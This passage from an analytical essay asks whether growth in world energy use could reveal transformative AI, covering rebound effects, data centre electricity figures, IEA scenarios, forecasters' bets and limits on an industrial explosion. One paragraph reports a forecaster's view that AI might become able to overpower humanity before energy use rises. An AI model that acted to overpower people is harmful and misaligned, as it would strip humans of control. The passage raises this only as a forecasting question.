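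To include those effects, economists mostly use computable general equilibrium models, systems of equations describing how firms and households respond to prices. Researchers make energy more productive in the model, usually at no cost, and compare the result with a run without that improvement. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 21 such studies and found an average rebound of 58 percent. Twelve studies using other methods averaged 71 percent. Brockway and colleagues concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings.

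Estimates vary widely around the averages. A 5 percent efficiency gain in all industries gave a rebound of about 30 percent in a model of the United Kingdom and more than 130 percent in a model of Scotland. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so in the model cheaper Scottish power led to more exports. A world total would include any energy the buyers saved as a result, so backfire in one country doesn't necessarily mean backfire worldwide.

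Other researchers have tried to measure rebound from past data. One team looked for drops in American energy use that neither prices nor GDP could explain, treated them as efficiency gains, and found the savings disappeared within about four years. Stern, a member of that team, accepts that critics can question whether it had isolated efficiency gains.

### The dispute about backfire

Economists disagree partly because nobody can observe what energy use would have been without an improvement. They have to calculate it, and the answer depends on numbers that are hard to measure. In one simple model that Stern describes, economy-wide rebound in the short run is

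R = σ / (1 − s),

where s is the share of energy in total costs and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily firms can use energy in place of labour and machines. Energy's share is typically 10 percent or less in rich countries. With a share of 10 percent, rebound is 67 percent if σ is 0.6 and 111 percent if σ is 1. Stern cites research that puts σ somewhere in that range, so in this model the evidence can't settle whether backfire is normal. Another economist's model used much lower values, averaging 0.33, and gave a rebound of only 38 percent.

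The two sides also study different improvements. Stern considers new technology that lowers costs. If a government instead forces people to buy efficient but more expensive appliances, the extra cost leaves them with less to spend on other things, and energy use can fall by more than the rule requires.

A group of economists argued in *Nature* in 2013 that backfire was a distraction and that economy-wide rebound was at most 60 percent. *Energy Emergence*, a review from the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, concluded that rebound could erode much of the expected saving, and in some cases all of it. Historical comparisons support the higher estimates. Developing countries use about as much energy per unit of output as rich countries did at the same income, even though the products they buy are far more efficient. The savings from efficiency have been offset, but the comparison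 can't show that cheaper energy services were the cause, because people may also buy more energy-intensive goods as they get richer.

### Saturated demand and the energy test

AI could make boilers, engines, lamps and factories more efficient, and the effect on energy use would depend on how much more heat, transport, light and goods people wanted. If the price of fuel is constant, the energy that each person uses for a service grows at roughly

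g_E = θ·g_Y + (ε − 1)·g_a,

where g_Y is the growth of income, g_a is the growth of efficiency, and θ is the income elasticity, the percentage by which people increase their use of the service when their income rises by 1 percent. The table uses Fouquet and Pearson's elasticities for lighting in three decades. It assumes that AI raises the efficiency of lamps by 5 percent a year while incomes grow by 2 percent.

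| Elasticities from | θ | ε | Growth in light used | Growth in energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890s | 3.3 | 1.4 | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| 1950s | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5% | −0.5% |
| 2000s | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.6% | −1.4% |

The same technical progress makes energy use rise quickly with the first set of elasticities, stay almost level with the second and fall with the third. A flat energy curve therefore doesn't show that AI is unimportant, since people could be getting much more from the same energy. The world total also combines countries at different stages, so it might hardly change if AI lowered energy use in rich countries and raised it in poor ones.

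A rising curve is just as hard to interpret. In the 1890s case, growing incomes account for 6.6 of the 8.6 percentage points. If AI had improved the lamps but had not contributed to the higher incomes, it would be responsible for less than a quarter of the rise, but energy statistics would show only the total.

Backfire alone is very unlikely to meet the 30 percent threshold. Even if demand for every energy service were as elastic as British demand for light in the 1860s (ε = 1.7), efficiency across the whole economy would have to improve by about 45 percent in a single year. Britain's total use of artificial light rose about thirtyfold between 1850 and 1900, its fastest half-century in the record, but this averaged only 7 percent a year, even though demand was far from saturated.

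Rebound could also mislead forecasters who compare actual energy use with official projections. Brockway and colleagues found that the models behind the main climate and energy scenarios omit most of the ways rebound occurs. In nine of fifteen scenarios, final energy use per unit of GDP falls by more than 2.4 percent a year during the 2020s, twice the average rate since 1971. If it fell at the old rate, the world would use about 13 percent more energy after ten years than a scenario with a 2.4 percent decline projects. A forecaster who treated that scenario as normal might attribute the difference to AI.

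## Data centre electricity from 2010 to 2026

Computing has become more efficient even faster than lighting did. Data centres, the buildings full of servers that run websites, cloud services and AI, are therefore a modern example of efficiency gains offsetting growth in demand. They are also where AI's energy use appears first. In the 2010s efficiency gains offset almost all of the growth in demand, but they have since offset less of it.

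### Two phases

Between 2010 and 2018 the world's data centres increased their computing by 550 percent but their electricity use by only about 6 percent, to roughly 205 TWh, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025). Electricity use per unit of computing therefore fell by about 84 percent, or 20 percent a year. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the United States, where data centre consumption stayed flat through the decade. Cloud computing, social media and video streaming became widespread in those years with almost no effect on energy statistics.

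Data centres' electricity use began to rise quickly when companies started filling them with accelerators, chips that perform the many parallel calculations AI needs. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of a 2025 report, puts consumption at about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, after five years of growth averaging 12 percent a year. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives newer figures of 360 TWh in 2023, 416 in 2024 and 485 in 2025. Consumption grew by 17 percent in 2025, and by about 50 percent in data centres that specialise in AI.

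The IEA calculates these totals from server shipments, the servers' typical power draw and the overhead for cooling, not from meter readings. It calls data on the sector patchy. Its projections depend on how fast people adopt AI and how quickly suppliers clear their backlogs.

| IEA case | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds: slow adoption, local obstacles | 833 | 942 |
| High Efficiency: same demand, faster savings | 868 | 1,013 |
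| Base | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off: strong adoption, fewer bottlenecks | 1,008 | 1,637 |

The IEA's base case still has data centres using about 3 percent of world electricity in 2030, the same as in its 2025 report, even though investment has boomed since. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to more than triple their electricity use by 2030, to about 465 TWh, which implies about 150 TWh in 2025.

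Even the Lift-Off case is only 7 percent above the base case in 2030, because physical shortages limit how fast companies can build data centres. Delivery takes two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Analysts think the scarce supply of memory chips can support at most 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year through 2027. If all of those servers ran at full power all year, with 30 percent extra for cooling and other overheads, each year's additions would use about 285 TWh a year, or 0.16 percent of the world's primary energy.

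Epoch AI estimates faster growth. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centre power requirements have roughly doubled every year, and that American AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. At full load, 100 GW would use 876 TWh a year, about twice the 426 TWh that the IEA projects for all American data centres in 2030. The forecasts differ less in capacity. The IEA also expects about 100 GW in America by then, but its figure covers every kind of data centre, and it assumes that they run at about half of capacity on average.

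### Efficiency against demand

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, write the electricity that AI uses as

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t),

where S(t) is the amount of computing and γ(t) is the energy each unit of computing takes. Electricity use rises whenever S grows faster than γ falls.

The computing per watt of leading AI chips has risen by 30 to 40 percent a year over the past decade, according to the IEA. AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the computing per watt of all their equipment also rose by 35 percent, their total computing would have roughly doubled (1.5 × 1.35).

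Software has improved faster than chips. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, and Google reported a 33-fold fall in the energy used by a typical text prompt in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. The IEA calculates that ten billion queries a day, about as many as all internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year even at one watt-hour each, which is less than 1 percent of what data centres consume.

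Companies must therefore be building for heavier work, such as training, video and agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The IEA estimates that the chips running one medium-sized model use about 0.05 watt-hours for a short text and about 50 watt-hours when the model works as an agent and reasons at length. The agent's task takes about a thousand times as much electricity, so replacing short texts with such tasks would cancel a thousandfold improvement in efficiency.

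*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* gives a reason to expect this to continue. Reasoning models keep improving with more computing, both in training and while answering, so developers can use any efficiency savings to produce better answers. Demand for this kind of computing is still far from saturated, which leaves room for a rebound effect. Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* reports that Google's electricity use rose by more than 140 percent between 2021 and 2025, or about 24 percent a year, although the company kept improving its efficiency. The increase had already passed the outer bounds of a 2023 projection by researcher Alex de Vries-Gao.

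Savings from cutting overhead are also running out. The IEA measures overhead by power usage effectiveness, a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Older sites have ratios of 1.5 to 1.7, so moving work out of them saves a lot. The largest operators' sites already average 1.13, so removing their remaining overhead would save only 12 percent of their electricity.

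Kim and colleagues added an AI computing sector to a model of the American energy system to see when demand grows faster than efficiency. If efficiency never improves, AI uses about 420 TWh a year by 2030 and 830 TWh by 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. If efficiency rises slowly, by 180 percent a decade (about 11 percent a year), electricity use falls modestly below those levels. If it doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity use falls so low that they call the result implausible and treat it only as a stress test.

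Changing the price elasticity of demand for computing from −0.2 to −1.2 moved electricity use in the model by no more than 5 percent. Income had a much larger effect. In the main runs, a 1 percent rise in income raises demand for AI computing by 2.5 percent. Increasing that figure to 3.5 percent raised mid-century electricity use by about 150 percent. Rapid efficiency gains outweigh the effect of rising incomes, but once efficiency levels off, growing incomes push electricity use up again.

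The rapid case is close to what chips have achieved, since doubling efficiency every 2.34 years means improving it by about 34 percent a year. In the model, that pace almost eliminates AI's electricity use, but actual use is soaring because demand for computing is growing much faster than in the model. Without efficiency gains, the model's computing grows by only about 3.5 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, whereas *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American AI computing more than tripled in 2025. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, computing would need an income elasticity of about 35 to double in a year. The model is useful for showing how strongly electricity use depends on continued efficiency gains, but it doesn't account for companies that build far ahead of current demand.

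### How far data centres are from the threshold

A 30 percent rise in world primary energy consumption would be 54,000 TWh, which is 130 times the electricity data centres used in 2024 and 111 times what they used in 2025.

The multiple shrinks if the comparison includes the fuel that power stations burn. Ostrovsky estimates that roughly 65 percent of data centres' energy is nonrenewable. If the power stations that supply this share turn a third of their heat into electricity, each TWh that data centres use takes about 2.3 TWh of primary energy. That figure is probably a little high, because modern gas plants are more efficient.

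| Source of the electricity | Primary energy for data centres in 2025 (TWh) | Share of world primary energy | Extra needed for a 30% rise, as a multiple of 2025 use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solar or wind | 485 | 0.3% | 111 |
| 65% nonrenewable | 1,115 | 0.6% | 48 |
| All coal | 1,455 | 0.8% | 37 |

Counting fuel brings the threshold closer by a factor of two or three, but data centres remain far below it. Cost is another obstacle. According to the IEA, the most advanced AI data centres cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. Using 54,000 TWh in a year would take about 6.2 billion kilowatts of data centres running continuously. At $45,000 per kilowatt, these would cost about $277 trillion, or roughly two and a half years of world output. Even with coal power, which would reduce the electricity needed to 18,000 TWh, the cost would be about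 $90 trillion.

If AI's electricity use doubled every year from 150 TWh in 2025, with the same mix of power sources, and all other energy use grew by 1.5 percent a year, the 30 percent test would first be met in 2034. By then AI would be using about 77,000 TWh of electricity a year, 2.7 times what the whole world used in 2025, and an industry of that size would be obvious without energy statistics. If all the power were solar, the test would be met in 2036.

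### AI's effect on energy use elsewhere

Data centres use such a small share of the world's energy that the test depends mainly on how AI affects factories, transport and incomes. Two studies have tried to estimate these effects, and both found them to be small.

*Watts and Bots* (Harding and Moreno-Cruz, 2024) estimates that AI adoption would raise American energy use by 28 petajoules a year (7.8 TWh), or about 0.03 percent. The paper combines survey ratings of how much AI could help with each of 19,265 work tasks into an exposure score for each of 55 American industries. Following the economist Daron Acemoglu, it assumes that companies find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks and save 27 percent of the labour cost on each. Each industry then produces slightly more and uses proportionally more energy.

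The result depends almost entirely on the assumed savings. If AI did every exposed task at no cost, the same formula would give about 450 petajoules, still less than half a percent of American energy use. But the formula assumes AI only makes existing work cheaper. It leaves out new products, changes in what the economy makes, and robots that build more robots. Google funded the study, which used energy data from 2014.

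The IEA made a more detailed estimate. It started from OECD economists' estimate that AI would raise world GDP in 2035 by 1.3 to 3.8 percent above its baseline, and ran these increases through its models of energy use in each major economy. In those models, world energy demand rises by 0.9 to 2.6 percent, or 6 to 19 EJ. The agency's online summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives a slightly wider range of 1 to 4 percent. Energy demand rises by only about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent of extra output, because most of the growth is in services and in countries where energy demand has stopped rising with income.

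In the baseline, energy demand in rich countries falls until 2035. At the top of the AI range, AI adds just enough demand to cancel this fall, so total energy use stays level and AI's effect is not visible in it.

The top of the IEA's range for economic growth (19 EJ) plus its Lift-Off case for data centres (about 4 EJ more than in 2025, excluding fuel losses) gives a rough ceiling of 23 EJ over ten years. That is about 12 percent of the 194 EJ (54,000 TWh) that the test requires in one year. The IEA warns against combining its estimates, because they differ in scope and certainty, and it thinks that AI could also save about 14 EJ by making industry, buildings and transport more efficient.

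These models assume that people adopt AI tools gradually. The test was designed for a boom, and the IEA cites one scenario closer to that, in which AGI raises economic growth to 18 percent a year. If energy use again rose by 0.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in output, it would grow by about 13 percent a year. That would exceed a 10 percent threshold but not the 30 percent one.

### 2024 to 2026 as a live test

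AI has advanced quickly over the past three years. World energy use grew by no more than 2 percent in either 2024 or 2025, while world output grew by just over 3 percent in each year. World electricity use rose by about 800 TWh in 2025, and data centres accounted for only about 70 TWh of the increase. Counting the fuel used to generate that electricity, data centres added about 0.1 percentage points to growth in world energy use, less than coal added in the 1830s.

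AI companies grew much faster than data centre electricity use. Major providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier, according to the IEA. Ostrovsky estimated in July 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing 10.6-fold a year, and that ChatGPT had gone from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion. Large technology companies and AI cloud providers plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, more than the whole American energy sector invested in 2024.

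The investment boom has barely affected energy statistics because so much of the cost of AI is chips. Spending the entire $715 billion on data centres at $45,000 per kilowatt would buy about 16 GW of capacity. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 140 TWh a year, less than 0.1 percent of world energy consumption.

Energy figures miss most of the growth in AI output. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that in 2025 the American AI sector's electricity bill doubled, its computing slightly more than tripled, and its quality-adjusted output rose about 24-fold. Better chips account for the gap between electricity and computing, and better software for most of the gap between computing and output.

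Whether the energy test has failed depends on the definition of TAI. Under definitions based on economic growth, it has correctly given no signal, because world output is growing at its usual pace and nobody has recorded a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The early signs of an economic effect are modest. American labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, one of the fastest in two decades, but the IEA considers the causes uncertain.

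But the test would also have been negative if a transformation were already under way. In the scenario where AI's electricity use doubles every year, energy use grows at an ordinary pace until about 2030, and the test is not met until 2034. Someone who gave that scenario a 20 percent chance in 2024 should still give it about 20 percent after seeing the energy totals for 2024 and 2025, because those totals would be almost the same either way. The negative result is accurate, but it gives almost no information about what comes next, and even less to people who care about Kokotajlo's point of no return, which could come before any growth in output.

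The 2026 total will be even harder to interpret because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in late February disrupted oil and gas supplies, which will probably affect world energy use far more than AI does. Electricity use is still growing strongly. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts increases of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027, but attributes them to industry, appliances, electric vehicles and air conditioning as well as data centres.

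### Measures closer to AI

Forecasters could watch data centre electricity use, which is a narrower measure than world energy use. The table shows the IEA's figures beside those of Korinek and McKelvey, who express computing as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Measure | Latest value | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| World primary energy | 655 EJ (2025) | 1.3% |
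| World electricity use | 28,600 TWh (2025) | 3% |
| Data centre electricity | 485 TWh (2025) | 17% |
| Electricity of AI-focused data centres | about 150 TWh (2025) | 50% |
| Capacity of 21 large American AI sites | over 6 GW (early 2026) | about 110% |
| American AI computing | 10.7 million H100 equivalents (2025) | 214% |
| American AI output, adjusted for quality | 24 times its 2024 level (2025) | 2,271% |

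Measures more closely tied to AI are growing faster. The last four measures would already have met a 30 percent growth threshold, although the world economy has not been transformed. The threshold that suits world energy use would therefore be useless for them, and each would need its own threshold.

AI's share of world electricity is the simplest candidate. AI-focused data centres now use about 0.5 percent, and the test could be when they pass 10 percent. If their use doubled every year, their share would reach about 13 percent in 2030, four years before the 30 percent energy test was met. In the IEA's base case, their share would still be below 2 percent in 2030.

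This share would be harder to determine than total energy use, because it comes from a model of server shipments and the companies do not publish the breakdown. It would also miss AI that runs in robots, cars and factory equipment, which the IEA expects to move some electricity demand out of data centres. Because it measures how much companies have built, a speculative boom could raise it even if few customers wanted what they built. Investors were already growing more cautious about this risk in late 2025.

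The IEA has used satellite images to track 21 very large AI data centres in the United States, each with a planned capacity of 600 MW to 5 GW. Based on completed floor space, it estimates that their total ready capacity tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW. Such estimates could be published within months, whereas the world energy total for a year comes out the following June. However, a finished building may still be waiting for chips or power, and the method works less well for small sites.

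Planned capacity would be a much worse measure, because many projects will never be built. Large projects waiting to connect to the Texas grid, most of them data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, nearly three times the state's record peak demand. Equipment orders are firmer evidence, because buyers commit money. Gas turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA. Deliveries take around five years, so orders give some warning of new generating capacity, but utilities also buy turbines for reasons unrelated to AI.

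In a Bank of Canada staff working paper, Korinek and McKelvey build their index from electricity use. They take projections of how much power American AI data centres use and divide it among types of chip according to each type's power rating and share of the stock, which gives the hours each type runs. Multiplying these hours by rental prices gives spending on AI computing, which rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. A separate estimate based on chip sales is roughly consistent with this one.

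They then adjust for quality. The price of AI text at a fixed level of performance falls by about 97 percent a year, but answers become about 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of a given piece of work falls by about 94 percent, and a dollar buys about 16 times as much work as a year earlier. For the computing companies use for research and training, they assume that better methods make each unit about three times as productive each year.

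Several of these steps are weak. The electricity figures are projections from 2024, and the equal split of computing between research and use is based on anecdotal evidence. The quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and a model that scores much higher on a test may be only slightly more useful to a business. Korinek and McKelvey estimate, as an upper bound, that the improvement would have added 4 percentage points to American growth in 2025 if all of it had passed directly into final output.

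The AI sector produces vastly more each year, but so far its prices have fallen so fast that its net output was only about $250 billion in 2025, under 1 percent of the American economy. Korinek and McKelvey expect this to change if AI becomes a close substitute for human workers. Buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of with last year's models, so the price might stop falling and the extra output could start to show up in GDP. If AI prices fell more slowly while its share of GDP rose, that would be a more direct sign of the shift than any measure of electricity, and it could appear years before world energy use changed.

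## The forecast of a thousandfold rise in energy use

Some forecasters expect energy use to rise by far more than 30 percent. In November 2023, Habryka hosted *AI Timelines*, a written debate between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI). Habryka asked them in what year AI systems could replace 99 percent of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely, and in what year "humanity or its descendants" would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023.

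| | Remote work automatable (median) | Thousandfold energy use (median) | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2031 | 4 |
| Cotra | 2036 | shown only as a line on a graph | – |
| Erdil | 2063 | 2177 | 114 |

Their median forecasts for remote work were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Erdil's energy date lay beyond the edge of the graph in *AI Timelines*, so it is taken from a caption. Kokotajlo's comes from a later exchange with Vasco Grilo, a reader of the debate.

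Kokotajlo and Erdil differ by 36 years on when AI will be able to do office work and by 146 years on when energy use will have risen a thousandfold, so most of their disagreement about energy concerns what happens after AI can do office work. Kokotajlo's two dates imply that energy use would grow more than fivefold every year between them, while Erdil's imply growth of about 6 percent a year. Even Erdil's forecast is bold, because a thousandfold rise by 2177 requires energy use to grow by an average of 4.6 percent a year from 2023, slightly faster than it grew in its fastest period, from 1960 to 1978.

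Erdil's long gap comes partly from doubt about the software. Erdil gave a one in five chance that automating remote work would take more than 175 years, and those scenarios also push back the forecast date for the rise in energy use. Erdil also distrusted arguments with wild conclusions, and gave a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years as the main example. Erdil wrote that one can tell a convincing story in which it happens and another in which it doesn't. Another participant replied that models and debates are a better guide than a feeling that a conclusion is wild. The three spent nearly all of their time on remote work, so the debate contains little argument about energy itself.

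### Grilo's proposed bet

Grilo wanted to turn Kokotajlo's 2031 forecast into a bet that would settle sooner. If energy use grew at a constant rate from 2023 and reached 1,000 times its starting level in 2031, it would be √1000, or 31.6, times that level in 2027. Grilo offered to pay Kokotajlo €10,000 if Our World in Data's figure for 2027 was more than 31.6 times the figure for 2023, and to receive €10,000 if it was less.

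Kokotajlo answered that the growth would not be constant. He expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year, and "some sort of crazy robot-powered self-replicating economy" within another three years. Only then would energy use take off. His median for energy use in 2027 was the same as Grilo's, which at recent growth rates is about 1.08 times the 2023 level.

Two people who expect the same number can't learn from it which of them is right. In Bayes' rule,

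odds after = odds before × P(data | Kokotajlo's view) / P(data | Grilo's view),

and the fraction stays close to 1 for as long as both views predict ordinary growth. It moves only when the boom has begun. If energy use rose a thousandfold in the three years after superintelligence, it would grow tenfold a year. The total for the first year of the boom would come out the following June, by which time consumption would have more than tripled again.

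The lag is worse for anyone worried about losing control, because AI might be able to overpower humanity well before energy use surges. Another reader asked why the energy boom should take four years after the automation of remote work. Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI would become able to do remote work, then to overpower humanity, then to do all work, probably within a single year. Replacing the workers and building the new economy would take longer.

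The debaters found observations that would change their minds earlier. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which AI advances in steps to superintelligence in 2026, and each debater gave a probability of AGI by 2027 after each step.

| What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Many people use a general-purpose AI agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Agents keep learning on the job and roughly double AI researchers' output | 90% | 75% | 30% |
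| AI does nearly all of one laboratory's research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

By the last row all three are close to certain, though Erdil would be much less certain if the AI could do only the research and not the laboratory's other work. Each of these steps could happen without a visible change in world energy use. In early 2025 Cotra reported substantially shorter timelines because agents had improved almost twice as fast as expected on tasks lasting a few hours, and Erdil cut his median for remote work from 40 years to 30. Energy growth was ordinary while they made these revisions.

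Later, over dinner, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a better subject for a bet. Kokotajlo, who doesn't write code, expected that within 4 years AI assistants would be able to replace the engineers needed for most of Kokotajlo's machine learning experiments. Erdil thought this would probably not happen within 15 years. The terms are vaguer than an energy total, but the two forecasts differ about what will happen years before any boom.

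### Why few people would take the money

Grilo next suggested an even bet on superintelligence by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo objected that someone betting on it could collect only after AGI, when money would be worth much less, so even odds would be a bad deal for anyone who thought it only slightly more likely than not.

The usual remedy is to pay the person who expects AGI up front. Grilo would pay Kokotajlo $10,000 immediately, and Kokotajlo would return $20,000 in 2028 unless AGI had arrived. This amounts to a loan at about 19 percent annual interest, cancelled if AGI arrives, and Kokotajlo could borrow more cheaply elsewhere. He had already put off repaying student debt and bought a car on credit for this reason.

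Grilo calculated the bet's value from the other side. With a 90 percent chance of winning, the $20,000 had an expected value of $18,000. An investment of $10,000 growing at 5 percent a year would reach that amount in about 12 years (ln 1.8 / ln 1.05), so the bet was worthwhile only if it ended sooner. If good opportunities for donating the winnings also shrank by 5 percent a year, the limit fell to about 6 years. Grilo conceded that Kokotajlo would do better with a loan.

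Kokotajlo had nevertheless made similar bets worth about $1,000 in total, which he described as irrational gestures to prove he was serious. The lack of large bets on an energy boom is therefore poor evidence that nobody expects one. Grilo also offered inflation-proof stakes, which protect the winner's purchasing power but don't help if the winner no longer needs the money.

### From software to power stations

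Forecasters call the physical part of the boom an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more factories, power plants and robots, which build still more. Kokotajlo told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to automate AI research first, because that helps them most. He expects people outside these companies to be mostly doing their jobs as before when the companies' systems become superintelligent.

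The software stage can leave world energy use almost unchanged, since automated researchers can run on chips that companies already own. Estimates of the energy that AI labour needs are also falling. *AI Energy Forecasts May Be Missing Large-Scale Inference* first assumed that an AI would process about 140 million tokens (word fragments) to do eight hours of human work, at $5 per million. It then used data on real use to cut these figures to about 10 million tokens and $1 per million, which lowers the cost of a day's work from $700 to $10. With the lower figures, energy looks like a serious constraint only if AI spreads very quickly through a large part of the economy.

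Running far more AI workers eventually takes more chips, and new chip factories are hard to staff. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how serious this obstacle is. If every employee of the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra expects companies to train AI on those skills, since chip supply limits their growth. Even so, the AI servers that suppliers can now deliver in a year add less than 0.2 percent to world energy use.

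The best figures on robot production come from Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). In 2025 the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, and output had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière doubt that this pace means much, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. They then consider a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so that demand is nearly unlimited, and ordinary human managers run the expansion. In that scenario, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

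One scarce part is the reducer, a gear unit that lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current production would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

Ten million robots drawing one kilowatt each around the clock would use 88 TWh a year, or 0.05 percent of world energy consumption, which is too little to notice in energy statistics.

A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent managers to buy car factories and convert them, directing unskilled workers through their phones. The fastest precedent is the Second World War, when American fighter production went from growing by 25 percent a year to nearly tripling every year. Kokotajlo guesses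 that superintelligence could transform an economy about five times faster than wartime governments did, since the best industrialists are already several times faster than typical ones. This argument is reasonable for management, but it applies less to steps such as setting concrete or calibrating machine tools, where a better manager may save little time.

People directed by AI could raise output a great deal before robots replace them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* treats this as the first stage of the boom, followed by factories that run without people. In one of its tables, more productive workers double physical output, better-run organisations triple it and extra manual workers double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. If energy use also rose tenfold in less than about nine years, it would have to grow by more than 30 percent in at least one of them. The test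 could then be met before robots did most of the work.

**Power plants and everything else.** Once machines do all the labour, growth depends on how quickly the whole stock of machines, buildings and materials can reproduce itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates this speed from input-output tables, government accounts of what each industry buys from every other. In simplified form,

g = (1 − c)·m − δ,

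where m is the value of new equipment that each dollar of equipment could make in a year if it made nothing else, c is the share of output that people consume, and δ is the share of equipment that wears out. If m were 1.1 and δ were 0.1, an economy that consumed nothing would double every year, and one that consumed half its output would grow by 45 percent.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses such tables for the United States and finds that physical output would double roughly every year. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* reports the same figure, even with heavy regulation. The two estimates use the same method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

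| What is growing | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use at its 2025 pace | 41 years | 410 years |
| Output of robotic arms, 2022–2025 | 8 years | 81 years |
| Output of four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 10 months | 8 years |
| The same after a wartime-style surge in demand | 5–8 months | 4–7 years |
| All physical output, fully automated | about 1 year | 10 years |
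| Robot economy, Kokotajlo's upper bound | a few weeks, possibly hours | under a year |

Kokotajlo's upper bound comes from biology. Grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and water, and algae double in hours, so physics permits growth that fast. But these examples don't show when anyone could design a factory that copies itself like grass.

A sector that doubles its energy use every year still takes time to affect the world total. Suppose fully automated industry starts with 1 percent of the world's energy use and doubles annually, while all other use grows by 2 percent a year. World energy use would grow by 15 percent in the fifth year and 24 percent in the sixth, and its growth would first pass 30 percent in the seventh. Total use would reach a thousand times its starting level in the seventeenth year.

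Cotra and Lee disagree about when such a sector could start. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years, meaning that AI systems and their robots, mines and factories could keep expanding without any human labour. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Lee points out that the company Starship's small delivery robots were working well on a university campus six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype that can match a person to a hundred million or more affordable, repairable ones. Cotra thinks robots' hardware is closer to adequate than their software, which would make progress in software the main constraint.

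### New power plants for a 30 percent rise

A 30 percent rise is about 54,000 TWh of primary energy. The table shows the new capacity needed to supply it, assuming that solar panels produce 15 percent of their rated output on average and that the other plants run 90 percent of the time. The comparisons are approximate.

| Source | New capacity needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 41,000 GW | nearly 70 times what the world installs in a year |
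| Nuclear | 2,300 GW | six times all existing reactors |
| Coal | 2,300 GW | about the whole existing coal fleet |

Nuclear and coal need much less capacity because they run for more of the year and because the statistics count their waste heat. But large power stations usually take five to ten years to build, so a sudden boom would have to rely at first on solar farms, which developers can finish in a year or two. Solar generation grew by 30 percent in 2025, but that pace would never meet the test unless every other source grew at least as fast.

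A solar-powered boom also has a speed limit, as a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out. Making panels takes energy, and the panels need time to repay it. If E is that payback time in years, and a share f of all electricity goes into making new panels, the fastest possible doubling time is

T = E·ln 2 / f.

Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them. If all their electricity went into making new panels, the supply could double in about eight months. If two-thirds went to robots, mines and other factories, doubling would take about two years. Doubling every year on solar power alone would leave less than a third of the electricity for everything except making panels, unless panels generated the energy used to make them sooner. A thousandfold rise in three years would require doubling every 3.6 months. Even if all the electricity went into making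 panels, each panel would have to generate the energy used to make it in about five months. Fossil fuels could speed up the early doublings, since burning them returns the energy used to extract them much sooner.

### Precedent against growth rates

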